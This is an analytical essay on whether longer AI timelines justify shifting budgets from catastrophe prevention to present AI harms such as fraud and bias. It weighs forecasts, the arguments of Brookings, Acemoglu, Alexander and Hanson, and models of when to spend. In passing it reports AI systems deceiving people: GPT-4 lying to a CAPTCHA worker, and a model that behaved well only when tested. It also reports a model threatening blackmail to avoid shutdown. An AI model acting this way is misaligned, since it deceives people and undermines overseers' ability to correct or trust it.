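# Whether longer AI timelines justify putting present harms ahead of distant catastrophe

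## The question and its terms

AI systems in use today hurt people, for instance through fraud and biased decisions. More capable systems that do not yet exist might do damage on the scale of a whole civilisation. Money that governments and charities spend on one of these problems is mostly unavailable for the other, and people have argued for years about how to divide it. Some people hold that if very advanced AI is a long way off, the harms happening now should come first.

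Suppose a ministry has a fixed budget for AI risks and spends most of it on preventing catastrophe. Its advisers long gave 2032 as their median date for transformative AI, meaning they thought it as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. Now they say 2045. Should the ministry move money to reducing present harms?

Whether a date thirteen years away justifies putting present harms first depends a good deal on what the advisers mean by that date and how likely they still think an earlier one is. Putting present harms first has strong appeal because thirteen years is a long time and people are already losing their savings to voice-cloning scams.

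### What the terms cover

*Present harms* are the damage that AI systems in use today already do. They include a hiring program marking down women's applications, a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts, surveillance by face recognition, and the loss of jobs to software.

An *AI catastrophe* is a civilisation-scale disaster caused by advanced AI. Human extinction is the extreme case. Permanent loss of control, where AI systems hold so much power that people can no longer correct them or switch them off, would also count, even if everyone survived.

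*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some researchers study the internal computations that produce a model's answers; others design training that rewards a model for honest reports over pleasing ones. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the core challenge "steerability" in the title of a 2025 essay, and treats where to steer as a separate question. The distinction matters for the ministry because a fraudster could use a perfectly steerable model to commit fraud, so success in alignment would leave many present harms unresolved.

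*Transformative AI* is the hardest of these terms to define, and timelines are estimates of when it will arrive. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His examples included systems that outperform people in a wide range of jobs or make major contributions to science or engineering. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a comparison of the competing definitions, found it far from obvious what it would mean for advances like Karnofsky's examples to add up to a change on that scale.

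The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, sets the threshold at the point where the changes become civilisational. AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) would meet it, and so would AI that had made half of all people permanently unemployable or doubled the global rate of technological progress. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that these milestones differ a lot from one another and that none is easy to date. People might disagree for years about whether AI "could take over". Ord agreed that the milestones are vague but argued that a more precise one, such as AI able to do 99% of today's remote jobs, would require planners to make a second forecast, about how that milestone relates to the deadline for solving alignment. It would also prompt debate about whether the last 1% are jobs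 that people will reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons.

Ord's choice seems better for a ministry that wants to know how long it has. A definition that includes both possibilities would be AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, or to take control from people if misaligned. The drawback is that two forecasters who give different dates may be predicting different events. Many surveys instead use artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, but the exact threshold differs in every survey.

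### What a median leaves out

A person's *timelines* are a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. For example, someone might assign some probability to arrival by 2030, a higher probability to arrival by 2045, and the remainder to later dates or never. *Longer timelines* means that the distribution has shifted towards later dates. The median can move much later while a good part of the probability of early arrival remains.

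In an invented example, a ministry's advisers think that either present methods will be enough, given more computing power, or an important discovery is still missing. They have a forecast for each case and weight it by how likely they think that case is. At first they put the chance that present methods are enough at two in three. Then a run of disappointing results persuades them to lower it to one in four.

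| Chance of transformative AI by the end of | If present methods are enough | If a discovery is missing | Advisers' forecast before | Advisers' forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 5% | 35% | 16% |
| 2032 | 70% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 2045 | 95% | 35% | 75% | 50% |

The median forecast for arrival has moved from 2032 to 2045, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 has fallen by more than half. The ministry should not ignore that change. But the chance is still about one in six, and few people would call a catastrophe with those odds remote.

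Real forecasts are just as spread out. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that it comes within five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is one of the best-known proponents of short timelines. His distribution in Ord's essay peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then and about a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

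The forecaster Ege Erdil comes closest to the ministry's advisers. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Erdil also puts about 20% on an intelligence explosion (AI speeding up its own development until it surpasses every human expert) before 2029. The two figures are for different milestones, so they are not points on the same probability curve. Still, an official who heard only "2040" would not know that Erdil sees a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years. Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, puts the probability of the same event above 50%, and by Patel's account the two agreed that either probability is high enough to make a plan necessary.

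Ord uses an analogy to criticize officials who take uncertainty as permission to pick the date they like. A mayor learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as though it won't erupt because experts find that outcome credible too. A ministry makes the same mistake if it hears a forecast of 2045 and plans for an uneventful 2030.

### How "long" timelines got shorter

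The old argument for putting present harms first came from people who thought advanced AI was much further away than 2045 is now. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, describes how the vocabulary changed. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it was bold to suggest that anything like human-level AI might appear in the first half of the century. Toner points to an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%.

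People with "short timelines" then thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to begin preparing at once, with safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at the leading companies. They thought a danger two decades off was already urgent because preparations might have a *lead time* of decades, meaning the time between starting research or an institution and having it work.

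People with "long timelines" answered that nothing suggested AI would get very advanced in, say, the next 30 years. They argued that worrying about advanced AI was therefore premature and that attention should go to bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. Toner thinks the debate made perfect sense given each side's premises.

By 2025 both "short timelines" and "long timelines" referred to shorter periods than they once had. Short timelines now meant a few years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was saying that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Many staunch defenders of long timelines had come down to 10 or 20 years, according to Ord's summary of Toner's point. In October 2025 Patel published an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy under the title "AGI is still a decade away", which treats a decade as a long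 time, though ten years earlier it would have seemed short.

This takes away much of the support for the old argument. The short-timelines camp used to say that work must start now because AI was ten to twenty years away. As of late 2026, the ministry's new median is 19 years away, and an adviser with a 19-year median in 2016 would have been firmly among the alarmists. So the ministry cannot adopt the old sceptics' conclusion just because its date has moved back and people call the new timeline "long". It needs some other reason for the switch. The necessary preparations might take far less than 19 years, or the claim of people being harmed now might be equally strong whatever the date, but neither follows from the forecast.

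A reader of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that long timelines had become short only among people Toner knows in technology circles. The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether an AI could soon do their jobs. The physicists laughed and said not in their lifetimes. The reader conceded that physicists may not know the latest AI, but added that AI people may not know the latest physics and may badly underestimate the task.

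Laughter from one roomful of people is weak evidence, and part of the objection looks wrong, because the shift in estimates extended beyond the author's acquaintances. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of predictions from five types of expert, found that every group had brought its estimates forward in recent years.

The reader does have a point about where the groups ended up. In 2025, Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who work on AI full time and were both formerly at the research group Epoch AI. The interview opens with a segment headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) drew on a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI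 exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, said 2047.

The panel set a high bar for AGI, which had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least nine tenths of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That bar explains some of the lateness of the panel's forecast, though probably not all of it. Multiplying the panel's figures together gives roughly a one in five chance of AGI by 2039, so even these forecasters leave considerable room for an early arrival.

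Most forecasts have shortened during 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. An adviser whose median had just moved 13 years later would be unusual today. But forecasts sometimes lengthen. Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace 99% of remote workers was once 2027, and it had moved later by the time *AI 2027* came out. And anyone who agrees with the expert panel about 2050 already faces the ministry's problem, even if their forecast hasn't changed.

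### Three choices inside the ministry's question

The question "Transformative AI is further off, so should we move the money?" involves at least three decisions, and a later median forecast affects each one differently.

The ministry has to choose which problem to prioritise, present harms or catastrophe, by comparing what a pound achieves against fraud or biased software with what it achieves against extinction or loss of control. The comparison depends partly on the *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which a planner marks down a future cost against a present one, because discounting makes a later catastrophe count for less. It also depends on *neglectedness*, or how little effort a problem receives, because the tenth official working on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth.

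The ministry also has to choose between spending now and spending later. It could keep its whole catastrophe budget for catastrophe and put it in a reserve until 2038, when officials would know far more about the systems they had to guard against. Waiting has *option value*, the extra worth of keeping choices open while so much is uncertain. But some of the work may be *serial*, meaning that its steps must be done in order, in which case a large sum in 2038 could not buy what a modest sum would have started in 2026. A reserve does nothing for today's fraud victim, so showing that the ministry should wait does not show that it should put present harms first.

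The ministry also has to choose how much of this year's spending against catastrophe should prepare for early arrival and how much for late arrival. For arrival by 2030, it might fund emergency plans and security at the companies that lead today. For arrival in 2045, it might train doctoral students or help to found a new research field, both of which are on Ord's list of projects that produce results only after some years. The choice depends on the probability of each timeline and on *leverage*, which is how much a given effort changes the outcome if that timeline turns out to be the true one. If the ministry believed its advisers, it could move some money from emergency planning to doctoral grants without changing the split between present harms and catastrophe.

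The old long-timelines camp in Toner's account treated two of these decisions as one. It held that preparing now would waste effort and that the effort should go to bias and surveillance instead. The first claim is about timing, but the second is about which problem deserves the effort. It needs its own argument, because money withheld from catastrophe prevention could also be held in reserve or spent on malaria nets.

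## The case for putting present harms first

Earlier proponents of long AI timelines needed a separate argument for spending on present harms, and several writers have since supplied one. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives the fullest version.

Brookings agrees with people who fear catastrophe that alignment is a major unsolved problem, and it cites examples from existing systems. When researchers told GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA (a test that keeps bots off websites) by hiring a human, the model falsely told the worker that it had poor eyesight. One of Anthropic's models sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down. Brookings thinks building generally intelligent AI would be extremely risky until researchers make some progress on such problems. But it wants policymakers and researchers to give most of their time to more urgent risks, because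 resources are limited and general intelligence looks "remote", which leaves "plenty of time" to work out how to align a superintelligence.

With its premises made explicit, the argument runs like this:

1. Money, staff and political attention are scarce, so effort that goes to catastrophe is lost to present harms.
2. A catastrophe is unlikely within the planning period.
3. Present harms are certain, measurable and fixable.
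4. Work on catastrophe can wait at little cost.
5. So present harms should come first.

Brookings makes most of this argument explicitly. Other supporters put more emphasis on scarcity and the harms themselves, and some barely rely on the timeline forecast.

### Scarce attention and certain harms

Supporters of putting present harms first complain more about limited attention than about any other scarce resource. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who argued for present harms in The Atlantic in 2023, attended the US Senate's first AI Insight Forum that September. According to MIT Technology Review's *An inside look at Congress's first AI regulation forum* (2023), Raji found the meeting full of technology chief executives who oversold what AI could do, with too few people from outside the companies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made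 a similar complaint about the Senate's plans, warning in the institute's *Big Tech moves fast, DC doesn't* that fear-mongering about future harms can distract from the many things legislators could do immediately.

Whether one worry really crowds out the other is a factual matter, and anecdotes about the Senate can't settle it.

Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, also treats AGI as a distraction from better-defined goals, but mostly objects to companies and governments making it the aim of AI research. Someone terrified of AGI could agree with nearly all of that argument. Salvaggio also cites a survey in which 77% of AI researchers preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. People who fear extinction would presumably give the same answer, so the result is not evidence for putting present harms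 ahead of catastrophe.

The present harms of AI are well established. Scientific American has listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. Remedies exist for many of these harms. According to the research institute Data & Society (2023), its director, Janet Haven, asked a Senate session on "guarding against doomsday scenarios" for data protection rules, civil rights protections and the option not to use AI.

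Present harms may not all be measurable. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. One of their complaints is that talk of catastrophe pulls attention away from "harder-to-quantify but immediate impacts". The damage that misinformation does to an election, for example, is hard to measure, though wrongful arrests are easy enough to count. A ministry that paid only for what it could measure might neglect some of the harms AlgorithmWatch most wants it to address.

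### Is advanced AI remote?

Much of the support for calling AGI remote came from one survey. It accompanied AAAI (2025), a report by 24 researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society. Of the 475 people who responded, about two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation and about a fifth were students. The most quoted finding is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

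That question is about a method. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more discovery, and expects that discovery in 2028, would answer "very unlikely" and still have very short timelines. Salvaggio's headline, about researchers not believing that AGI is imminent, presents the answer as a claim about timing. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* is closer to the survey question. Respondents could also skip topics. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be based on answers from fewer than 475 people.

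Surveys that ask for dates are less reassuring. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. They gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. That date sounds remote, but they also gave it a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s.

Much of the other evidence is now out of date. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Brookings had also written that scaling had hit a wall, and that newer techniques brought smaller gains, limited to science, mathematics,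 logic and coding. But AI research mostly requires those skills, so the limitation was never very reassuring. The AI Now Institute, in its account of the AGI debate, endorsed the view that AI can only remix what people have made, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical discoveries that models now make.

The expert panel whose median forecast for AGI was 2050 had its own reasons. Anyone else who argues that AGI is remote now needs better evidence than the texts from 2025 contain.

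### Can the work wait?

Even if Brookings had been right about the date, its conclusion would still depend on the claim that work on catastrophe can wait without much harm, which I think is the most important claim in its argument.

If work on preventing a distant catastrophe can wait without increasing the risk, that is almost enough to justify putting present harms first, however terrible the catastrophe would be, because today's victims benefit from the delay. But if prevention takes many years, the work may be urgent even when the catastrophe is remote.

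Brookings argues at length that general intelligence is far off but says very little about whether the work can wait. It concludes directly from the weakness of today's agents that there is plenty of time. That depends on how long the work takes as well as on how long is left, and Brookings estimates only how long is left, and only loosely. Its preferred summary comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said AGI would take "years, maybe decades". A few years may not be enough for a problem that Brookings itself calls unsolved.

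With a median forecast of 2045, the ministry is already late if solving alignment takes 25 years. If it takes eight, the ministry could begin in 2037 and finish in 2045, with an even chance of being too late. Waiting adds little risk only if the work is quick or money can speed it up later.

Brookings also cites a well-known remark by Andrew Ng, who led AI work at Google and then at the Chinese company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day be dying of pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes the remark with a different ending, "we'll have plenty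 of time to figure it out".

The two endings of the Mars joke give different reasons for waiting. In 2015 Ng's reason was that early work achieves nothing, while in the 2017 version it is that late work will be enough. Even if early work is useless, late work could still come too late, in which case nobody should relax. Brookings can't rely on the 2015 reason, because it says research on today's misalignment should continue and may give clues to the larger danger. Its argument therefore depends on late work being enough, and the joke gives no reason to believe that.

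Overpopulation on Mars also seems too convenient a comparison for AI risk. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion of "unfriendly AI", pointed out that several other things would have to happen first. A Martian colony would presumably also fill up over generations, so people would see the problem coming. Brookings describes a much faster possibility for AI, an intelligence explosion.

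The economist Robin Hanson has a more developed argument for waiting, but it supports a reserve and not a switch to present harms.

### Acemoglu, Alexander and the wildfires

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a shorter version of the case when AI was much weaker. In *The AI we should fear is already here*, published in the Washington Post, Acemoglu (2021) pointed to displaced workers, the surveillance of Uyghurs in China, the use of AI in bail and sentencing decisions, and damage to democratic debate. He concluded that people should recognise these harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

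In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Scott Alexander (2021) replied that the existence of a present harm is not evidence for or against a future one. He imagined someone hearing that climate change could cause mass famine by 2100, pointing out that it already contributes to wildfires, and concluding that nobody needs to worry about famine.

This is a little unkind to Acemoglu, who may have meant only that the harms of 2021 deserved more attention than the later danger. He could say that without denying the later danger, but he needed to explain why it could wait, and he didn't. The nearest he came was to observe that AI had nothing "close to true reasoning".

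Alexander published his readers' objections, with his answers, in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. Eugene Norman objected to the climate analogy because warming now and warming in 2100 are the same process at different stages, while narrow AI, which does a single kind of task, need not lead to superintelligence. Alexander answered that the line between narrow and general AI was already blurring. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, could also learn chess, and became the world's best chess player within a day. Alexander expected learning programs to keep getting more general, and they have.

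Even if Norman's objection were correct, it wouldn't have helped Acemoglu's case. If narrow AI has no connection with superintelligence, its harms aren't evidence about superintelligence either way.

A reader called Lizard Man argued more convincingly that fixing today's problems will certainly teach people something about the later threat, if there is one, while work on a hypothetical superintelligence won't necessarily fix today's problems. Alexander mostly agreed, and had said something similar in his first essay, but he doubted that present work would be enough. Programmers in 1970 couldn't have predicted the computers of 2000, but they could have predicted that storing years as two digits would eventually cause trouble. A little forethought would have saved a lot of rewriting in 1999.

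Alexander also questioned Acemoglu's evidence of present harm. Acemoglu had called AI's effects on jobs perhaps its most ominous, and reported that firms that raise their use of AI by 1% cut hiring by about 1%. But the paper that figure came from, which Acemoglu co-wrote, found no discernible relationship between exposure to AI and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. In 2021, job loss was not among the best-documented present harms.

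Acemoglu has since come to think much more highly of what AI can do. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that people who still call AI a "stochastic parrot", a machine that produces plausible-sounding noise, must have their heads in the sand. He admires its mathematical proofs. But he still wants society to redirect AI towards helping workers, and he also wants a stronger safety net and limits on the dominance of big technology companies. His concern for present harms therefore probably never depended much on AI being weak.

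### Reasons that hold at any date

People whom AI has already wronged have a claim of justice that does not depend on any forecast. If police arrest a man because software mistook his face for someone else's, he is owed a remedy whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2080. Loi and colleagues build on this idea, favouring a rights-based view in which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They object to calculations that multiply a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future people, because no present injustice could outweigh the result.

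This seems to me the sturdiest reason on the list, especially where the government itself did the harm.

The case for putting present harms first supports a firm duty to correct particular wrongs. It doesn't show that present harms should always come first, because a catastrophe in 2045 would kill many people who are alive now, and they have rights too. An official can worry about these people without taking future generations into account.

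Loi and colleagues also distrust the probabilities, which come from experts' personal judgments about something unprecedented. That criticism is fair, but if such judgments are too unreliable to justify spending on preventing catastrophe, they can't justify calling AGI remote either. This undermines Brookings's case, which depends on AGI being remote, but not AlgorithmWatch's, which rests on rights.

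Another advantage of work on present harms is that people can check whether it succeeded. AlgorithmWatch studied language models' safeguards against election misinformation during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. A developer can fix that and researchers can test the fix at the next election, but nobody can run the same check on human extinction. Alexander thought this might be the best argument for doing only near-term work, since it is hard to fix a problem before knowing what form it will take.

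He answered that researchers can build small versions of later problems in the laboratory. He described an AI that learned to recognise when it was being tested, behaved well during the test, and then returned to its faulty behaviour. The Brookings commentary gives similar examples. As models misbehave in more revealing ways, alignment researchers get more of the feedback that Ng lacked in 2015. The advantage of work on present harms has therefore shrunk, although a laboratory test is still weaker evidence about a catastrophe than one election is about the next election.

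Another reason, according to critics of the industry, is that companies gain when people talk about distant AI. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed data centres' effect on the climate by saying that people were failing to solve climate change anyway and AI had a better chance. In the AI Now Institute's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, Myers West says that people like Altman, the head of OpenAI, "position accountability right out into the future". Tech Policy Press's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* notes that Altman signed a statement on extinction risk around the time he suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe over planned rules on copyright, privacy and policing.

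*AGI Hype*, an essay on an online forum, argues that AI companies have a profit incentive to steer policymakers towards preparing for AGI. If governments focus on AGI and it never arrives, companies get to sell a controllable and profitable technology under loose rules. If governments regulate existing AI instead, companies lose some of their power. If AGI does arrive, the effect on the industry is unclear under either policy.

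The critics disagree about what the companies want, though. In 2017 Ng complained that hype about evil AI was whitewashing job displacement (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). By 2023 he was telling an interviewer that large companies were stoking fears of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI (SiliconANGLE, 2023). On that account the companies want heavy regulation, but according to *AGI Hype* they want light regulation. Perhaps they want heavy rules for their rivals and light ones for themselves, but that theory is hard to test because it fits both outcomes. The AAAI report adds that it is reasonable to wonder whether companies benefit at all from a story in which their product ends humanity.

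A company's motives also have little bearing on whether its forecast is right. One commenter on *AGI Hype* expected AGI soon and saw no reason to change that view just because dishonest people found it useful. The author replied that policymakers should weigh arguments from the whole field before dividing their effort, rather than rely on what companies tell them. A ministry should get its forecasts from outside the industry, but those forecasts might still predict that AGI will arrive soon.

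Finally, fixing today's systems may help with tomorrow's. Brookings hopes that research on present misalignment will provide "valuable clues" to the more distant risks. Alexander gives the example of research into how AI systems reach their decisions, which could explain a parole algorithm now and later reveal whether an AGI was hiding its goals. Loi and colleagues argue that human rights violations can erode democracy, and that eroded democracies may be unable to coordinate against an existential threat. About 56% of respondents to the ethics questions in the AAAI survey wanted the people working on short-term and long-term concerns to coordinate more.

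When work on present harms also helps prevent catastrophe, the ministry has less of a choice to make, because money spent on a parole algorithm can partly serve both goals. The overlap varies a lot from one harm to another. Learning how a sentencing program reaches its decisions might help researchers understand much more capable systems. Refunding people who lost their savings to voice-cloning scams is worth doing for their sake, but it won't teach anyone much about superintelligence.

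## The case for saving resources until advanced AI is closer

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI will eventually be a big enough part of the world to deserve plenty of effort, but that most people now working on its dangers have started too early. He gave his reasons in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, and restated them in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022).

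### Why Hanson would wait

Hanson starts from a general rule of waiting until a problem appears in a substantial form and then dealing with it. People can wait for real car crashes before working out how to prevent them, because each crash is small and local. Engineers do sometimes study disasters that haven't happened, as when they check every pipe that might burst and every strut that might break in a planned nuclear plant. But they work from a particular design, and in 2019 nobody had one for advanced AI.

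Waiting also gives invested money time to grow. Hanson combined the two points in his 2022 essay, arguing that people have usually controlled systems by knowing in detail how they work, and that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later.

He allows an exception for "foom", a scenario that his former co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for, in which a single AI system suddenly becomes powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. Nobody could predict when this would happen or influence the outcome afterward, so people would have to prepare now. Hanson gives an example in which advanced AI is on average two centuries away. If it will come in one jump that could happen in any year, the chance of it coming next year is 1 in 200, which he agrees is high enough to do something about. If it will come through a great many small advances, it might take 10% more or less time than expected,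 but there is effectively no chance of it coming next year.

Hanson expects small advances because innovation has mostly come in small steps. The best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and in every academic field the most-cited papers account for a small share of all citations. Citations seem a weak guide here, since they measure how researchers give credit, not how suddenly a machine gains an ability.

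He thinks that while AI is far off, 10 to 100 people are enough to consider what might go wrong and tell everyone else when to start. He wouldn't build a research field yet. He compares building one now to assembling experts on nuclear war in the year 1000, and says a field is worth building only if that would take about as long as the time left before anyone needs it.

The ministry whose median forecast is 2045 can accept that condition and still disagree with Hanson about what to do. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. His interviewers described research aimed at AI that might arrive within 20 years and resemble the systems that existed then. Hanson didn't object to that research under that assumption, and questioned only how likely the assumption was. The ministry's advisers give transformative AI an even chance of arriving within 19 years, so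 by Hanson's reasoning 2026 may be a sensible time to train people.

### Growth, knowledge and warning

If the ministry waits, its money grows and each pound buys more useful research, and these two gains multiply. Suppose it sets aside £10 million in 2026, its investments earn 5% a year after inflation, and a pound of research becomes 6% more useful each year because researchers have more revealing systems to study. Both rates are invented, but they are not unreasonably high. By 2038 the fund has grown to about £18 million and each pound does about twice as much, so the ministry can buy as much useful research as £36 million would have bought in 2026.

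Hanson's argument also depends on the ministry getting a warning in time to spend the money, because money still in the bank when the danger arrives will have bought nothing. The table shows how much research the ministry gets in each case, measured at 2026 prices.

| What happens | Ministry spends £10m in 2026 | Ministry saves it |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives after 2038 and the ministry spends in 2038 | £10m | £36m |
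| AI arrives in 2034, with a clear warning in 2031 | £10m | £17m |
| AI arrives in 2034 without warning | £10m | nothing |

With a three-year warning, saving produces more research even if AI comes early. A ministry that expected no warning would still get more research on average by waiting, unless it put the chance of AI arriving before 2038 above 72%. Its advisers put that chance between 25% and 50%.

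But that calculation treats every pound of research as equally valuable. The first £10 million probably matters more than the last, because it goes to the most obvious problems, and a ministry still saving when advanced AI arrived in 2034 would not have funded work on even those. So it has a reason to spend part of the fund early, even if waiting is better on average.

### Dickens's model of when to spend

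Dickens (2021), in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, worked out a spending schedule for this kind of choice. In his model, all donors to safety research share one pot of money. Each decade they decide how much to spend on research and invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough. If they have funded too little when it arrives, everyone dies. If they have funded enough, the AGI is friendly and they can spend whatever remains on other good things.

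As long as AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the next decade, donors should spend nothing. Within a few decades of the median date, they should spend about 3% of their capital a year. If the median date passes without AGI, they should slow down again, because Dickens chose a long-tailed probability distribution, in which the expected remaining wait grows as time passes without AGI.

He ran the model with different median dates for AGI. With a median around 2050, which he took from surveys, spending peaked at 3% a year. With a median 100 years away, donors spent nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median only ten years away, they spent just 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AGI hadn't arrived.

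The ministry's median forecast puts advanced AI 19 years away, which is already within the period when Dickens's donors spend. From a fund of £100 million, the ministry would spend roughly £3 million this year and keep £97 million invested. That £3 million is more than Hanson's minimal watch might cost, but far below emergency spending.

These low rates depend partly on what money is worth after AGI. An earlier version of the model counted only survival, and its donors spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything they had left at once. Someone who thinks savings will mean little in a world with friendly AGI should therefore spend faster than 3%. Dickens calls his work a toy model, and he thought it more likely than not that donors concerned with the long-term future were spending too slowly in 2021. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later paper from the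 Center on Long-Term Risk, allows for a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI in its model and also recommends spending more now.

### Money can wait, but researchers can't

Dickens assumed that donors can turn any sum into research instantly. Hanson assumes something similar. In the discussion under Wei Dai's post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, he wrote that "solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted." Other readers doubted that, partly because some research has to be done one step after another.

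Dai objected that the advice to wait makes no sense for researchers, because people who stay away from alignment today don't cause more alignment researchers to exist later. Hanson answered that it didn't matter whether they called it "resources" or "talent", because if nobody can move any of it there is nothing to discuss. But the distinction does matter to his argument, because a researcher can't save a year of work for later the way a fund can invest £10 million and have more to spend.

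Dai had a different objection to funders saving their money. He expected plenty of money to arrive once the danger was clearer, so a funder's savings would add to an already large pool. Funders already struggled to turn money into qualified researchers, and he expected that to continue. In the worked example, suppose so much other money has arrived by 2038 that an extra pound achieves only a quarter of what it otherwise would. The ministry's £36 million of research would then be worth only £9 million, and it would have done better to spend the £10 million in 2026.

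A reader asked Dickens how his model would change if labour were the scarce resource. He agreed that people can't save up labour, but said they can spend their time recruiting and training others, which is a bit like investing. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that training yielded a 20% return and that the median date was 2050. Under those assumptions, the best plan was to only build up the workforce until 2050, and then start research. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly. If he had, waiting would mean spending decades on field-building, which Hanson considers premature.

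### How much better is late work?

The 6% yearly gain in usefulness may be much too low. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, commented in 2023 that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to the catastrophe. He was replying to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post in which the AI company Conjecture criticised him for playing down the harm of speeding up AI. Christiano thought faster progress now would mean somewhat slower progress later, and that a year gained near the end would be worth more than a year lost now. He thought this made up for much of the harm of faster progress, but that faster progress was still probably harmful on balance.

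If research in 2038 is ten times as useful as research in 2026, saving the ministry's £10 million until then is equivalent to spending £180 million now. Even if so much other funding is available by then that each pound achieves only a quarter as much, saving is still equivalent to spending £45 million now. On these figures, Dai's objection about funding no longer defeats the case for saving.

Christiano qualified the tenfold figure by adding that the average gap was smaller, presumably because a minority of early work is worth a great deal, so a funder who can recognise good early projects gains less by waiting. He also wasn't advising anyone to stop early work. Dai had pointed out in the earlier exchange that Christiano was spending his own money on other people's alignment research, even though he didn't think foom very likely. Work can be worth doing now even if it is worth a tenth of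 what it might be later, especially if the people doing it would otherwise be unavailable later.

The general idea that the problem gets easier to study has wider support. AI Impacts interviewed several researchers who were optimistic about AI safety. Rohin Shah summarised four of those conversations, including his own, and reported that the researchers were more hopeful about solving the problem once they had more evidence about powerful systems.

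But late research may be so productive only because of what people learned early. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) compares two ways in which AI might speed up the work. If AI systems add their research to what humans do, human research today makes little difference to the total. If they multiply what human experts can do, the expertise people build now will be ten times as valuable when advanced AI is close. In that case, a ministry that had saved its money and trained nobody would have £18 million in 2038 but few people able to judge the research its AI systems were producing.

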